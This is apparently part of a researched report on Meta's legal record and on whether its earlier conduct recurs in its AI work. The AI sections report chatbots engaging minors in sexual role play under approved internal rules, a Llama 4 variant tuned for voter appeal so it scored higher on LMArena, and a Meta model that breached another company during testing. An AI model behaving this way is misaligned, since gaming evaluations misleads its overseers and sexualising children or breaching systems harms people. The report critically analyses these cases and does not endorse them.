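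The SEC offers a second route. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. But as with Haugen's complaints, the researcher has to present a danger to the public as something that misled investors. The stronger federal protection against retaliation applies only to people who went to the SEC before the company punished them, so someone who reported internally first could lose it.

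Wynn-Williams says her severance agreement barred her from any money from a claim that a government agency brought on her behalf. She argues that this breaks the SEC's rule, because a reward makes the risk of speaking bearable for many people. The SEC has fined other companies for making departing staff give up such rewards. Even so, an AI researcher offered such a clause may not know it is invalid, and may sign and stay silent.

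None of these laws would protect a researcher who took the same information to a newspaper or put it in a memoir. Nor would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the country who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations to their employer, federal officials or Congress. It would cover more than SB 53 because the danger would not have to be catastrophic. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights or force retaliation claims into arbitration. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats on 3 January 2027.

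## What juries, courts and regulators have found

Courts and regulators are well placed to judge whether whistleblowers are right, because they can order Meta to hand over documents, question its executives under oath and hear its defence. But they usually answer narrower questions than the whistleblowers raise, and many cases settle without a finding on even those.

### Three earlier cases about candour

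Before Haugen came forward, three authorities had already acted against Meta for misleading regulators, investors or users.

| Authority | What Meta had said | What the authority concluded or alleged | Sum | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, May 2017 | In 2014, while seeking approval to buy WhatsApp: it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically | Matching was already possible, and Meta's staff knew it | €110 million | Meta acknowledged the breach but called its errors unintentional |
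| SEC, July 2019 | To investors: someone might misuse users' data | Meta had known since 2015 that a developer had done so | $100 million | Neither admitted nor denied |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), July 2019 | To users: they could control who received their information | Apps could collect data about users' friends despite their settings, and Meta used phone numbers given for security to target advertising | $5 billion | Neither admitted nor denied |

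The smaller European case establishes more than the FTC's, because Meta accepted that it had given the Commission wrong information. The Commission called the breach at least negligent but did not find that Meta had lied. It left the merger in place, saying the false answer had not determined its approval.

The SEC's case concerned data that had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The SEC argued that a company misleads investors when it presents a known problem as a mere possibility, and Haugen's lawyers made a similar argument two years later. The SEC has announced no charges over her eight complaints. The agency rarely explains why it doesn't act on a complaint, so the lack of charges doesn't mean it rejected hers, but they remain unproved.

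The $5 billion penalty resolved the FTC's accusation that Meta had broken promises it made in a 2012 settlement. Two of the five commissioners voted against the new settlement, objecting that it was too lenient on Zuckerberg. Shareholders later sued over his role in the privacy failures.

### The New Mexico verdict

In a jury trial, New Mexico accused Meta of breaking the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by misrepresenting how safe its apps were for children. In a civil case like this, the jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

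On 24 March 2026, the jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its sites posed to young users' mental health and the danger of sexual exploitation, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). It ordered the company to pay $375 million. The Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the sum implies at least 75,000 violations. The total depends heavily on how the jury counted violations and does not measure the harm to children.

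Béjar told jurors at the trial that Instagram was very good at connecting people with whatever interested them, including adults whose interest was little girls. Besides testimony from former employees, the state had its own undercover investigation, Operation MetaPhile. Agents of Influence's *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* relays the state's view that the evidence showed Meta knew its design helped predators reach children and still promoted its apps as safe. Juries do not publish their reasoning, so nobody can say how much Béjar's testimony contributed to the verdict. But the verdict supports his central complaint that Meta's public statements made Instagram seem safer than it was.

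In the second phase Judge Bryan Biedscheid sat without a jury and heard three weeks of testimony on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally used that claim against conduct that endangers everyone's health or safety, such as polluting a river. On 6 August he ruled against Meta, comparing its platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads beyond its walls, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment.

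The 68-page ruling also went Meta's way on several points. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* reports that Biedscheid found WhatsApp did not contribute to the nuisance. He also refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms or to features such as infinite scroll, though he did not clear them of causing harm. He cited the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he also thought that the federal children's privacy law prevented him from requiring stricter age checks.

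Meta said it had been open about how hard it is to find and remove bad actors, and that the state's claims misrepresented the facts. It said it would appeal both the verdict and the ruling. The attorney general expected the appeals to take "months, if not years".

### One young woman in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the design of Instagram and YouTube had injured one person. The plaintiff, whom the court called KGM, was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, and notifications that bring users back at unpredictable moments. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

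Meta's lawyers attributed the plaintiff's problems to a troubled home life. Even if that was partly true, she could still win, because California law required only that the platforms' design be a substantial factor in her injury. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the danger. It awarded $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to a law scholar's analysis in DT Next, *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Meta is appealing.

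Half of the award was punitive. Californian jurors must find malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence before they can award punitive damages. That is a stricter test than they apply to negligence, although only nine of the 12 have to agree. The punitive award is therefore a more serious judgement on Meta's conduct than the modest sum suggests.

Meta's own surveys in 2019 left open whether Instagram makes teenagers ill or whether unhappy teenagers merely blame it. In this case, jurors who had heard experts from both sides decided that Instagram had helped make the teenager ill. They did not decide how many others it had harmed, so the verdict cannot support Haugen's claim about a significant share of teenagers. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and other juries may well disagree.

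### Zuckerberg's own decisions

When Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, KGM's lawyer showed him emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set targets for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps by more than 10 percent. In 2024 he had told the Senate that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising that time. Zuckerberg replied to the lawyer that Meta used to have such targets but had since changed its approach, and he strongly denied having misled Congress. The emails show that he personally pushed for longer use when Instagram was already popular with teenagers, but they are about a decade older than his Senate statement and do not refute it on their own.

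Brian Boland, a former vice-president who left Meta in 2020, told the same jury that he had come to believe Zuckerberg cared most about competition, power and growth. Boland had worked at the company for more than a decade, but this is his opinion of Zuckerberg's motives, and records of particular decisions are better evidence.

The clearest of these records concerns photo filters that mimic the effects of cosmetic surgery on a face. Meta temporarily banned them in 2019, and a senior design executive, Margaret Gould Stewart, proposed making the ban permanent. According to a lawsuit that Massachusetts filed in 2023, other executives supported her, but Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in April 2020. He wrote that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Stewart replied that she would support his decision but did not think it was the right one given the risks.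 The state disputed Zuckerberg's statement about the data because Meta had consulted outside experts who warned about the effect on girls.

Zuckerberg defended the decision in Los Angeles as a matter of free expression. That is a respectable argument for letting adults alter their own pictures, but it is weaker for 13-year-olds, whom Meta could have treated differently. The episode is persuasive evidence about priorities because Zuckerberg himself refused and gave the reasons. He made a similar decision that month when he protected the MSI score over a remedy that staff had proposed.

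The Massachusetts lawsuit also says that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, emailed Zuckerberg in August 2021 to ask for more staff to work on users' well-being, and had to repeat the request in November. If so, Béjar's unanswered email of October 2021 was one of several warnings Zuckerberg received within a few months, at least one of them from a senior executive. Massachusetts has since joined the August settlement, so no jury will decide whether its account is complete.

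Judges have been reluctant to hold Zuckerberg personally liable. In November 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases about social media and young people, dismissed claims against him in 25 lawsuits. The plaintiffs said he had directed Meta to conceal risks to children. She ruled that controlling a company is not enough to make him liable, and that they had not shown what he himself did to conceal anything. The New Mexico court also removed him as a defendant before the trial there. Neither decision disputes that he made the choices described above, but both are reasons not to attribute everything Meta did to him.

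### The August settlement

The states' trial in Oakland could have tested Béjar's evidence more fully than any earlier case. The court had rejected Meta's request to end the case without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's 30 June statement, *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Such a ruling means only that a reasonable jury could side with the states. On 10 August an appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal based on Section 230 and refused to halt the trial.

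The trial opened on 18 August. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, began testifying late on 25 August and defended Meta's record, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The parties announced their settlement the next day, before Zuckerberg could testify.

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the deal, and Texas made its own. The multistate deal resolves claims that Meta designed its apps to keep children hooked, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida rejected the terms as too lenient, and New Mexico is pursuing its own judgments.

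The reported totals of $17 billion and $18 billion are both maximums. Outlook India reports that the larger figure consists of $12.7 billion that Meta will pay over ten years and $5.3 billion that depends on TikTok and YouTube reaching comparable agreements. The package includes $1 billion for Texas and $459 million for old privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica. The guaranteed part averages about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

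Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on the day the parties filed it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, although some coverage described it as awaiting approval. At the hearing she also raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, an issue Meta had already lost on in the District of Columbia.

Her approval does not mean she believed the states. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by state attorneys general and Meta, sets out the test, which is whether an agreement is fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy. In the motion, Meta maintains that its actions were "reasonable and lawful at all times". The motion also mentions more than two years of settlement talks, so Meta had been considering a deal long before Béjar testified in Oakland.

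The settlement changes more of the apps' design than Biedscheid's order in New Mexico.

| | New Mexico order | August settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding against Meta | It created a public nuisance | None, and no admission |
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day by default; a parent can lift it |
| Night | No notifications from 10pm to 7am | Apps blocked from midnight to 6am by default; no notifications from 10pm to 7am |
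| Feed | No changes to algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay | Option of a feed that is not personalised; option to turn off autoplay; prompts after 15 minutes of scrolling |
| Age checks | No stricter verification | Measures to detect under-18s and remove under-13s |
| Oversight | Written reports twice a year for five years | Independent auditor who can raise concerns with the attorneys general |

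The settlement could go further because a company can agree to changes that a court cannot impose. In return, the states gave up the chance for a jury to decide whether Meta had deceived the public.

Some of the terms address specific criticisms. Meta must stop offering cosmetic-procedure filters to users under 18, six years after Zuckerberg declined to ban them for everyone. It must also improve how teenagers report harmful content and respond to 90 percent of those reports within six hours. These requirements address part of Béjar's complaint, but the six-hour target doesn't measure whether the responses help or how many teenagers receive sexual advances.

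Paying $12.7 billion could make sense even for a company confident of its innocence, so a payment of this size is not necessarily a confession. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If Meta thought it had a 90 percent chance of winning and that losing would cost $200 billion, its expected loss at trial would be 10 percent of that, or $20 billion. According to Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (08.30.26)*, many analysts thought the deal was an excellent result for Meta. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the company's shares closed about 1 percent higher that day.

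*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) says that the settlement forbids Meta from making "further" false or misleading statements about its safety features, which implies that Meta has already made some. The New Mexico jury found that it had, but the Oakland jury never reached the question. The ban could still matter a great deal, because a court can punish a company for breaking a judgment it agreed to. Its effect will depend on whether the auditor and the states check Meta's statements. The FTC's 2012 order also forbade Meta from misleading its users, and the agency took seven years to penalise it for doing so.

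### Claims that no jury has decided

The verdicts concern children on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. No jury has ruled on the whistleblowers' accusations about Meta's negotiations with China, its exemptions for prominent users, its treatment of research on virtual reality or its part in the violence in Myanmar. The arbitration against Wynn-Williams will not decide those accusations either.

Even if Haugen is right that Facebook's ranking promotes hatred, Meta can still win a lawsuit over it. The daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 attack on a Black church in Charleston sued Meta, arguing that its algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court ruled for Meta in 2025. It held that Section 230 protects how a company arranges other people's posts, so it did not have to decide whether the algorithm had the effect she alleged.

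New evidence may still come out, because the August settlement does not cover Florida's case or the lawsuits by individuals. About 1,200 school districts also have active claims against Meta and other companies. If any of these cases goes to trial, Zuckerberg might have to give the testimony that the Oakland settlement made unnecessary.

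## Whether the reported conduct recurs in Meta's AI work

The New Mexico lawsuit that Meta lost in 2026 also made public internal messages about the company's AI chatbots. These messages are the best evidence so far on whether the conduct described by earlier witnesses has continued in its AI work, because they record what safety staff advised and what colleagues told them Zuckerberg had decided. The other evidence comes from journalists' tests, a leaked rulebook and a departing chief scientist, not from the five main whistleblowers. A scandal in Meta's AI work repeats the earlier conduct only if people at the company made the same kind of choice again, which is not true of every case.

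### What the chatbots would say to a child

Meta AI, the company's general assistant, answers questions inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Nearly a billion people were using it every month by May 2025, according to a letter published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). Meta also offers AI characters, which are chatbots with a name and a personality that Meta or its users created. Some people treat these as friends or romantic partners, so the industry calls them companions.

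*Meta's AI chatbots were happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025) reports that employees in several departments had raised concerns that the chatbots would take part in "fantasy sex" with users of different ages, including minors. The Wall Street Journal heard of these concerns and began its own tests in January 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1040*. Over several months, its reporters posed as users of different ages in hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, and they published the results on 26 April. Both Meta AI and the character chatbots would discuss sex with users who had said they were underage, and sometimes took the conversation further than the user had. Some characters were programmed to play minors.

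Some of these conversations used celebrities' voices. NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children* reports that Meta had signed deals worth millions of dollars with performers including John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, and had assured them that it would not let the chatbots use their voices in sexual contexts. Meta either had not tested whether it could keep that promise or had made it knowing that it might fail, but the Journal's tests do not show which.

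Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how people normally use the chatbots, according to Analytics Insight's *Meta under fire for allowing AI chatbots to have sex talks*. The objection is fair on frequency, because a few hundred conversations by determined reporters cannot show how many real teenagers had similar ones. But safety tests are meant to reveal what a product will do when someone pushes it, as a curious 14-year-old will. Nick Clegg, Meta's former policy chief, had also worried in an internal email that sexual interactions could become the main thing teenagers used the companions for. This was only a forecast, but it came from a senior executive who did not think such use would be unusual.

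Meta tightened the chatbots' behaviour after the Journal's report. In further tests, some still acted out sexual scenarios with users who played children. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated 29 April and published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), senators wrote that this was no "innocent oversight" and accused him of again putting profit above children's safety. The Journal's tests alone could not support that charge, because they recorded how the chatbots behaved, not why.

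### The written rules

That August, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which gave some of those reasons. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reproduces the investigation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

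Rules like these shape a chatbot directly, because developers typically train one by having people grade sample answers against a written standard, then adjusting the model to produce more of the answers marked acceptable. Meta's document set out what employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. A bad example in it could therefore affect many conversations, whereas a moderator's mistake on Facebook usually affects one post.

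The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. One approved sample answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old as a masterpiece. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also stated that permissible answers were not necessarily ideal ones.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualised children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children only after Reuters asked about them.

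The passage is unlikely to be a drafting error, though one is possible in a document of that length. An error would have had to get past three departments and an ethicist, and the passage is precise enough to distinguish between two ways of describing a child's body. Messages that New Mexico later obtained make an error even less likely. In March 2024 employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use. Some people at Meta evidently regarded chatbot romance with teenagers as a product to build, although nobody has shown that this project was connected to the rulebook.

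Meta does not allow children under 13 on its platforms, yet its rulebook contained sample conversations with them, including the eight-year-old in the example. Senator Ed Markey complained about this in a letter that again urged the company to keep all minors away from its chatbots. Cayce Savage had described a similar gap between policy and practice in virtual reality, where most of the users she met sounded younger than 13. In both cases, Meta's staff realistically assumed that young children were present, while the company's official position was that they were not.

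The closest precedent in the earlier accounts is cross-check, the programme that exempted prominent users from rules that Zuckerberg had said applied to everyone. There too, Meta's written internal practice departed from its public rule, and Meta corrected the practice after a newspaper found out. In a letter to Zuckerberg the day after the Reuters report, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote that Meta had made "retractions only after this alarming content came to light".

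Other parts of the rulebook, which drew less attention, allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also allowed it to write a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post such material is different from the platform producing it. Meta's habits come from hosting users' posts, where leaving a post up is often the cautious choice. Those habits suit a chatbot much less well, because Meta supplies the chatbot's words.

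Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters raised, and the company declined to share the new version of the document. Outsiders can still test the chatbots, as the Journal did, but they cannot compare the results with what Meta now tells its contractors to accept.

### Zuckerberg's part in the decisions

When New Mexico sought Meta's records on chatbots, Meta argued in October 2025 that producing them was "entirely infeasible" with four months left before the trial, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The state won at a hearing on 7 November and made some of the messages public on 26 January 2026.

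The state concluded from the messages that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The individual messages, as described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), are more mixed.

| Date | Record | Content | Closeness to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Messages between Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, global safety head | Both oppose letting adults create romantic companions that are under 18 | None; they give their own views |
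| February 2024 | Message from an employee whose name the filing conceals | Zuckerberg wants explicit talk blocked for at least younger teenagers, and no adult romance with underage characters | The employee relays his view |
| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants rules "less restrictive than proposed", with racier conversation for adults | Someone else summarises his view |
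| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg has rejected parental controls | At least one step removed; managers of the AI group cited his decision |
| Before 2025 | Email from Clegg | He thinks Meta's approach to sexualised companions unwise | None; he gives his own view |

Nothing in the filing is in Zuckerberg's own words. The evidence of his role is therefore weaker than for the cosmetic-surgery filters, where he wrote the refusal himself. It is about as strong as the April 2020 note on the news feed, which a manager wrote after meeting him. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that even the documents it chose show Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage chatbots for romance.

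Stone is right about that, and headlines saying Zuckerberg simply blocked curbs left it out. Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis about romance between adults and underage characters. But the phrase "at least younger teens" left unclear what a 16-year-old could do, and Stone did not address the parental controls. One employee wrote that their side had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", meaning Meta's generative AI features, and that the AI group's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision". If the managers reported his decision accurately, Zuckerberg rejected a safeguard that would have left the chatbots unchanged for every adult and for every teenager whose parents did not object.

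The reason is harder to establish. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted the companions to be more "humanlike", and Meta would have lost young users if parents had imposed a ban, so Haugen's explanation that growth comes first fits the facts. However, the filing contains no message in which anyone gives growth as the reason. According to the meeting summary, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", and he later defended the filters similarly in the Los Angeles courtroom. He may simply dislike restrictions on what people can do with software, which would explain both decisions even if he gave no thought to revenue. The outcome is the same for a worried parent, but his motive matters for predicting what he will do when a restriction would not hurt Meta's growth or revenue.

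Sattizahn and Savage said that in the years after Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers discouraged staff from recording harms. The messages show that safety staff could still object plainly by email, whatever restrictions Meta had placed on research. Sinha wrote in January 2024 that he did not consider one of the planned products "advisable or defensible", and Davis agreed in writing that it "sexualizes minors". Sattizahn also said that managers wanted no record of Zuckerberg reviewing sensitive material. The filing contains nothing by Zuckerberg, which is consistent with that claim but would also be expected if he makes decisions in meetings, and the state chose which documents to publish.

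The jury in the Santa Fe trial found that Meta misled the public, but that verdict fits either side's account of the chatbot messages, so the trial did not resolve who had decided what.

### What teenagers can use now

In January 2026, days before the state published the messages and less than two weeks before the trial in Santa Fe began, Meta announced that it would block teenagers worldwide from its AI characters until a revised version was ready. The ban covers anyone who gave a teenage date of birth and those who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software classifies as minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Teenagers kept the general assistant, with protections Meta described as age-appropriate. Storyboard18's *No more AI friends as Meta blocks teen access to AI characters* notes that Meta was also preparing for the trial in Los Angeles.

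The timing suggests that Meta acted under pressure, but the step applied worldwide and went further than any court had then ordered. It came two years after Sinha's objection and nine months after the Journal's report. That is slow for a change Meta could make with its own software, but much faster than the roughly five years between Haugen's testimony and the states' settlement.

Parents have since gained some of what the safety staff had asked for. In April 2026 Meta began letting them see the subjects their teenagers raised with its AI inside its main apps. In July it added alerts for parents when a child's conversation with the AI turns to suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). In October it extended the supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn on supervision there can see the topics of the past seven days but not the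 conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). The assistant follows a "13+" standard for teenagers by default, and parents can choose a stricter one called Limited Content.

Showing only topics is a reasonable compromise, because teenagers may need to ask about sexuality or trouble at home without a parent reading every word. But a parent will not find out if the assistant behaves badly, because a label such as "relationships" would look the same whether it had given sensible advice or started flirting. Neither viewing topics nor choosing the stricter standard turns the assistant off, which is what the employees had pushed for in March 2024.

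All these protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Project Horton, the age study that Savage says Meta approved and then cancelled, was about the same problem in virtual reality. Meta now relies on software to estimate ages, and outsiders would need its error rates to know how many 14-year-olds still have adult access.

New Mexico's court added its own restrictions on chatbots in August 2026. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the order protects only children in that state and sets no deadline for Meta. Other states may follow. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called AI chatbots "a comparable concern" to social media on the day of the multistate settlement (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

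### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as the Journal's report. The dispute that followed was about whether Meta had made the model look better than it was, so it bears more on Meta's candour than on safety.

LMArena, a popular website for comparing language models, shows a visitor two answers to the same question without naming the models that produced them, and asks which is better. It turns many thousands of these votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated R should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)) of its contests against a model rated S. Two models with equal ratings should each win half, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent.

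A developer can raise its rating without making its model more knowledgeable. Suppose a model wins 50 out of 100 contests against an equal rival, and the developer then trains a version to write longer answers with emoticons and headings. If voters prefer this style in 14 of the contests the model used to lose, it now wins 64 and its rating settles about 100 points above the rival's, even though it makes the same factual mistakes as before. The developer can also test many versions and publish only the best score, which then reflects luck as well as style.

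Meta reported in its launch announcement that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models it released that day, had scored 1417 on LMArena. Meta released a different version for download. The developer Simon Willison reproduces the announcement in *llama 4*.

After users questioned the result, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Meta's announcement had said Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad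 range of other tests.

Meta had disclosed part of the truth by using the word "experimental" in its announcement and in the model's name on LMArena. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta gave no indication that the score came from a different version than the one it was offering for download. Asked about this, the company replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

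The proactive rate, Meta's old measure of how well it detected hate speech, misled people in a similar way. A careful reader could work out what each number covered, but most people took it to mean something more impressive. But a flattering leaderboard score might lead a programmer to choose the wrong model, whereas the proactive rate made it harder for Congress to see how much hate speech Meta was leaving up. Outsiders also exposed the leaderboard problem within days because they could test the downloadable model themselves, while it took a leak to reveal what the proactive rate left out.

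That safeguard disappears when a company keeps its best model on its own servers. People who test such a model for dangerous abilities have to trust that the company gave them the version it will release. Nobody has shown that Meta ever gave safety testers a special version, but the Llama 4 episode is a good reason for testers to check.

Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. A model trained that way can score well by remembering answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led generative AI at Meta, denied it outright. The LMArena affair does not prove him wrong, because that site has no fixed list of answers to memorise.

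### What LeCun said

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a company, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

LeCun's account goes further than LMArena's finding of one special version on one leaderboard, because he spoke of different models for different benchmarks. If he meant the standard tests in mathematics and programming as well, then no single Llama 4 model had earned all the scores that Meta advertised. He did not name the benchmarks in the remarks that other outlets quoted. He also did not say that anyone had trained on test questions, so his statement and Al-Dahle's denial can both be true.

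LeCun had reasons to speak harshly of Meta. Small (2026) reports in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* that Alexandr Wang became his manager after Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI. LeCun was 65 and Wang 29. Ngo (2026) reports in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* that LeCun said Wang had no research experience, but also that "he learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know". LeCun considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is developing an alternative, so he gains when people think less of Llama.

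Those interests should make readers cautious about LeCun's view of Wang and of Meta's prospects. They matter less for what he said about the benchmarks, because Wang joined after Llama 4 was released and LeCun could not hurt him by criticising it. The part of the claim that anyone can check is also correct. The more important weakness in his account is that he did not run the organisation that built the model. He was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he offered no documents.

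LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and that he "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". It is unclear from these remarks whether Zuckerberg was angry about the exaggerated results or about the failure they had briefly concealed, since the model had also disappointed its users and embarrassed the company in front of competitors. If he was angry about the exaggeration, his reaction could be evidence in Meta's favour, because a chief executive who punishes people for exaggerating results discourages others from doing the same. An internal rule on how Meta reports benchmark scores, adopted after April 2025, would suggest that the exaggeration was what angered him.

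### Recording employees to train AI

The third case concerns Meta's own staff. On 21 April 2026, Reuters reported on memos in which the company announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of employees in the United States. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which carries the Reuters text, the software would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots.

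Meta wanted the recordings to train agents, AI systems that operate a computer on someone's behalf. A language model learns to write from the large amount of text on the internet, but few people publish a record of every click they make while filing an expense claim. The recordings pair what was on an employee's screen with what the employee did next, and after enough examples a model can learn to predict the right click. Meta was particularly interested in tasks such as navigating menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Computing's *‘Very dystopian’*. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying of computers, "Our models need real examples of how people actually use them".

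The memos came from Meta Superintelligence Labs. One presented the programme as a way for everyone to improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Employees protested. They could not opt out of the data collection, according to the OECD's *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. A Meta spokesperson promised that managers would not use the data to assess performance.

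Two months later Meta suspended the programme. A security lapse had made employees' keystrokes, conversations and performance metrics visible to the whole staff, according to OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), and the company opened an investigation. The OECD database marks that summary as machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. If the exposed data did include performance metrics, that seems inconsistent with the earlier promise, although software that takes screenshots could have captured an appraisal that no one intended to use.

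This resembles Attaullah Baig's allegation that too many WhatsApp engineers could see users' personal data. In both accounts, Meta collected sensitive information for a legitimate purpose and then failed to control which employees could see it. But Baig's claims remain unproved, and users' contact details are different from an employer's records of what its staff do on its computers. One bad leak also doesn't prove that a company has a culture of carelessness. In Meta's favour, it stopped collecting the staff data once the problem came out, whereas Baig says it dismissed him for his warnings.

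The programme could also have deterred potential whistleblowers. An employee who drafts a warning about a model on a work computer might reasonably fear that the software will capture it, and in June a captured draft could have been open to every colleague. Safety staff who know that Meta is logging their keystrokes may write less freely than Sinha did in 2024, though nothing suggests that Meta designed the programme for that purpose.

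### Evidence of restraint

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If that was the reason, the delay is the clearest example in Meta's AI work of the company putting safety ahead of speed. A delay is costly for a firm that is spending so heavily on AI and trying to catch up with its rivals, so this one would be an important exception to Haugen's claim that Meta "consistently" chose profit, and one that involved Zuckerberg himself.

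So far the public mainly has his word for it. He mentioned the delay while implying that the AI industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so the story supported his position. Companies postpone products for many reasons, and safety is the one that reflects best on them. Meta could make the claim convincing by publishing what its testers found, what it changed as a result, and how the model performed when retested.

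Meta also disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had breached another company during testing, and rival laboratories reported similar incidents. The disclosure is some evidence of Meta's candour, since a company determined to hide unwelcome results would have tried to keep the breach quiet, though such an admission is easier when competitors are making it too.

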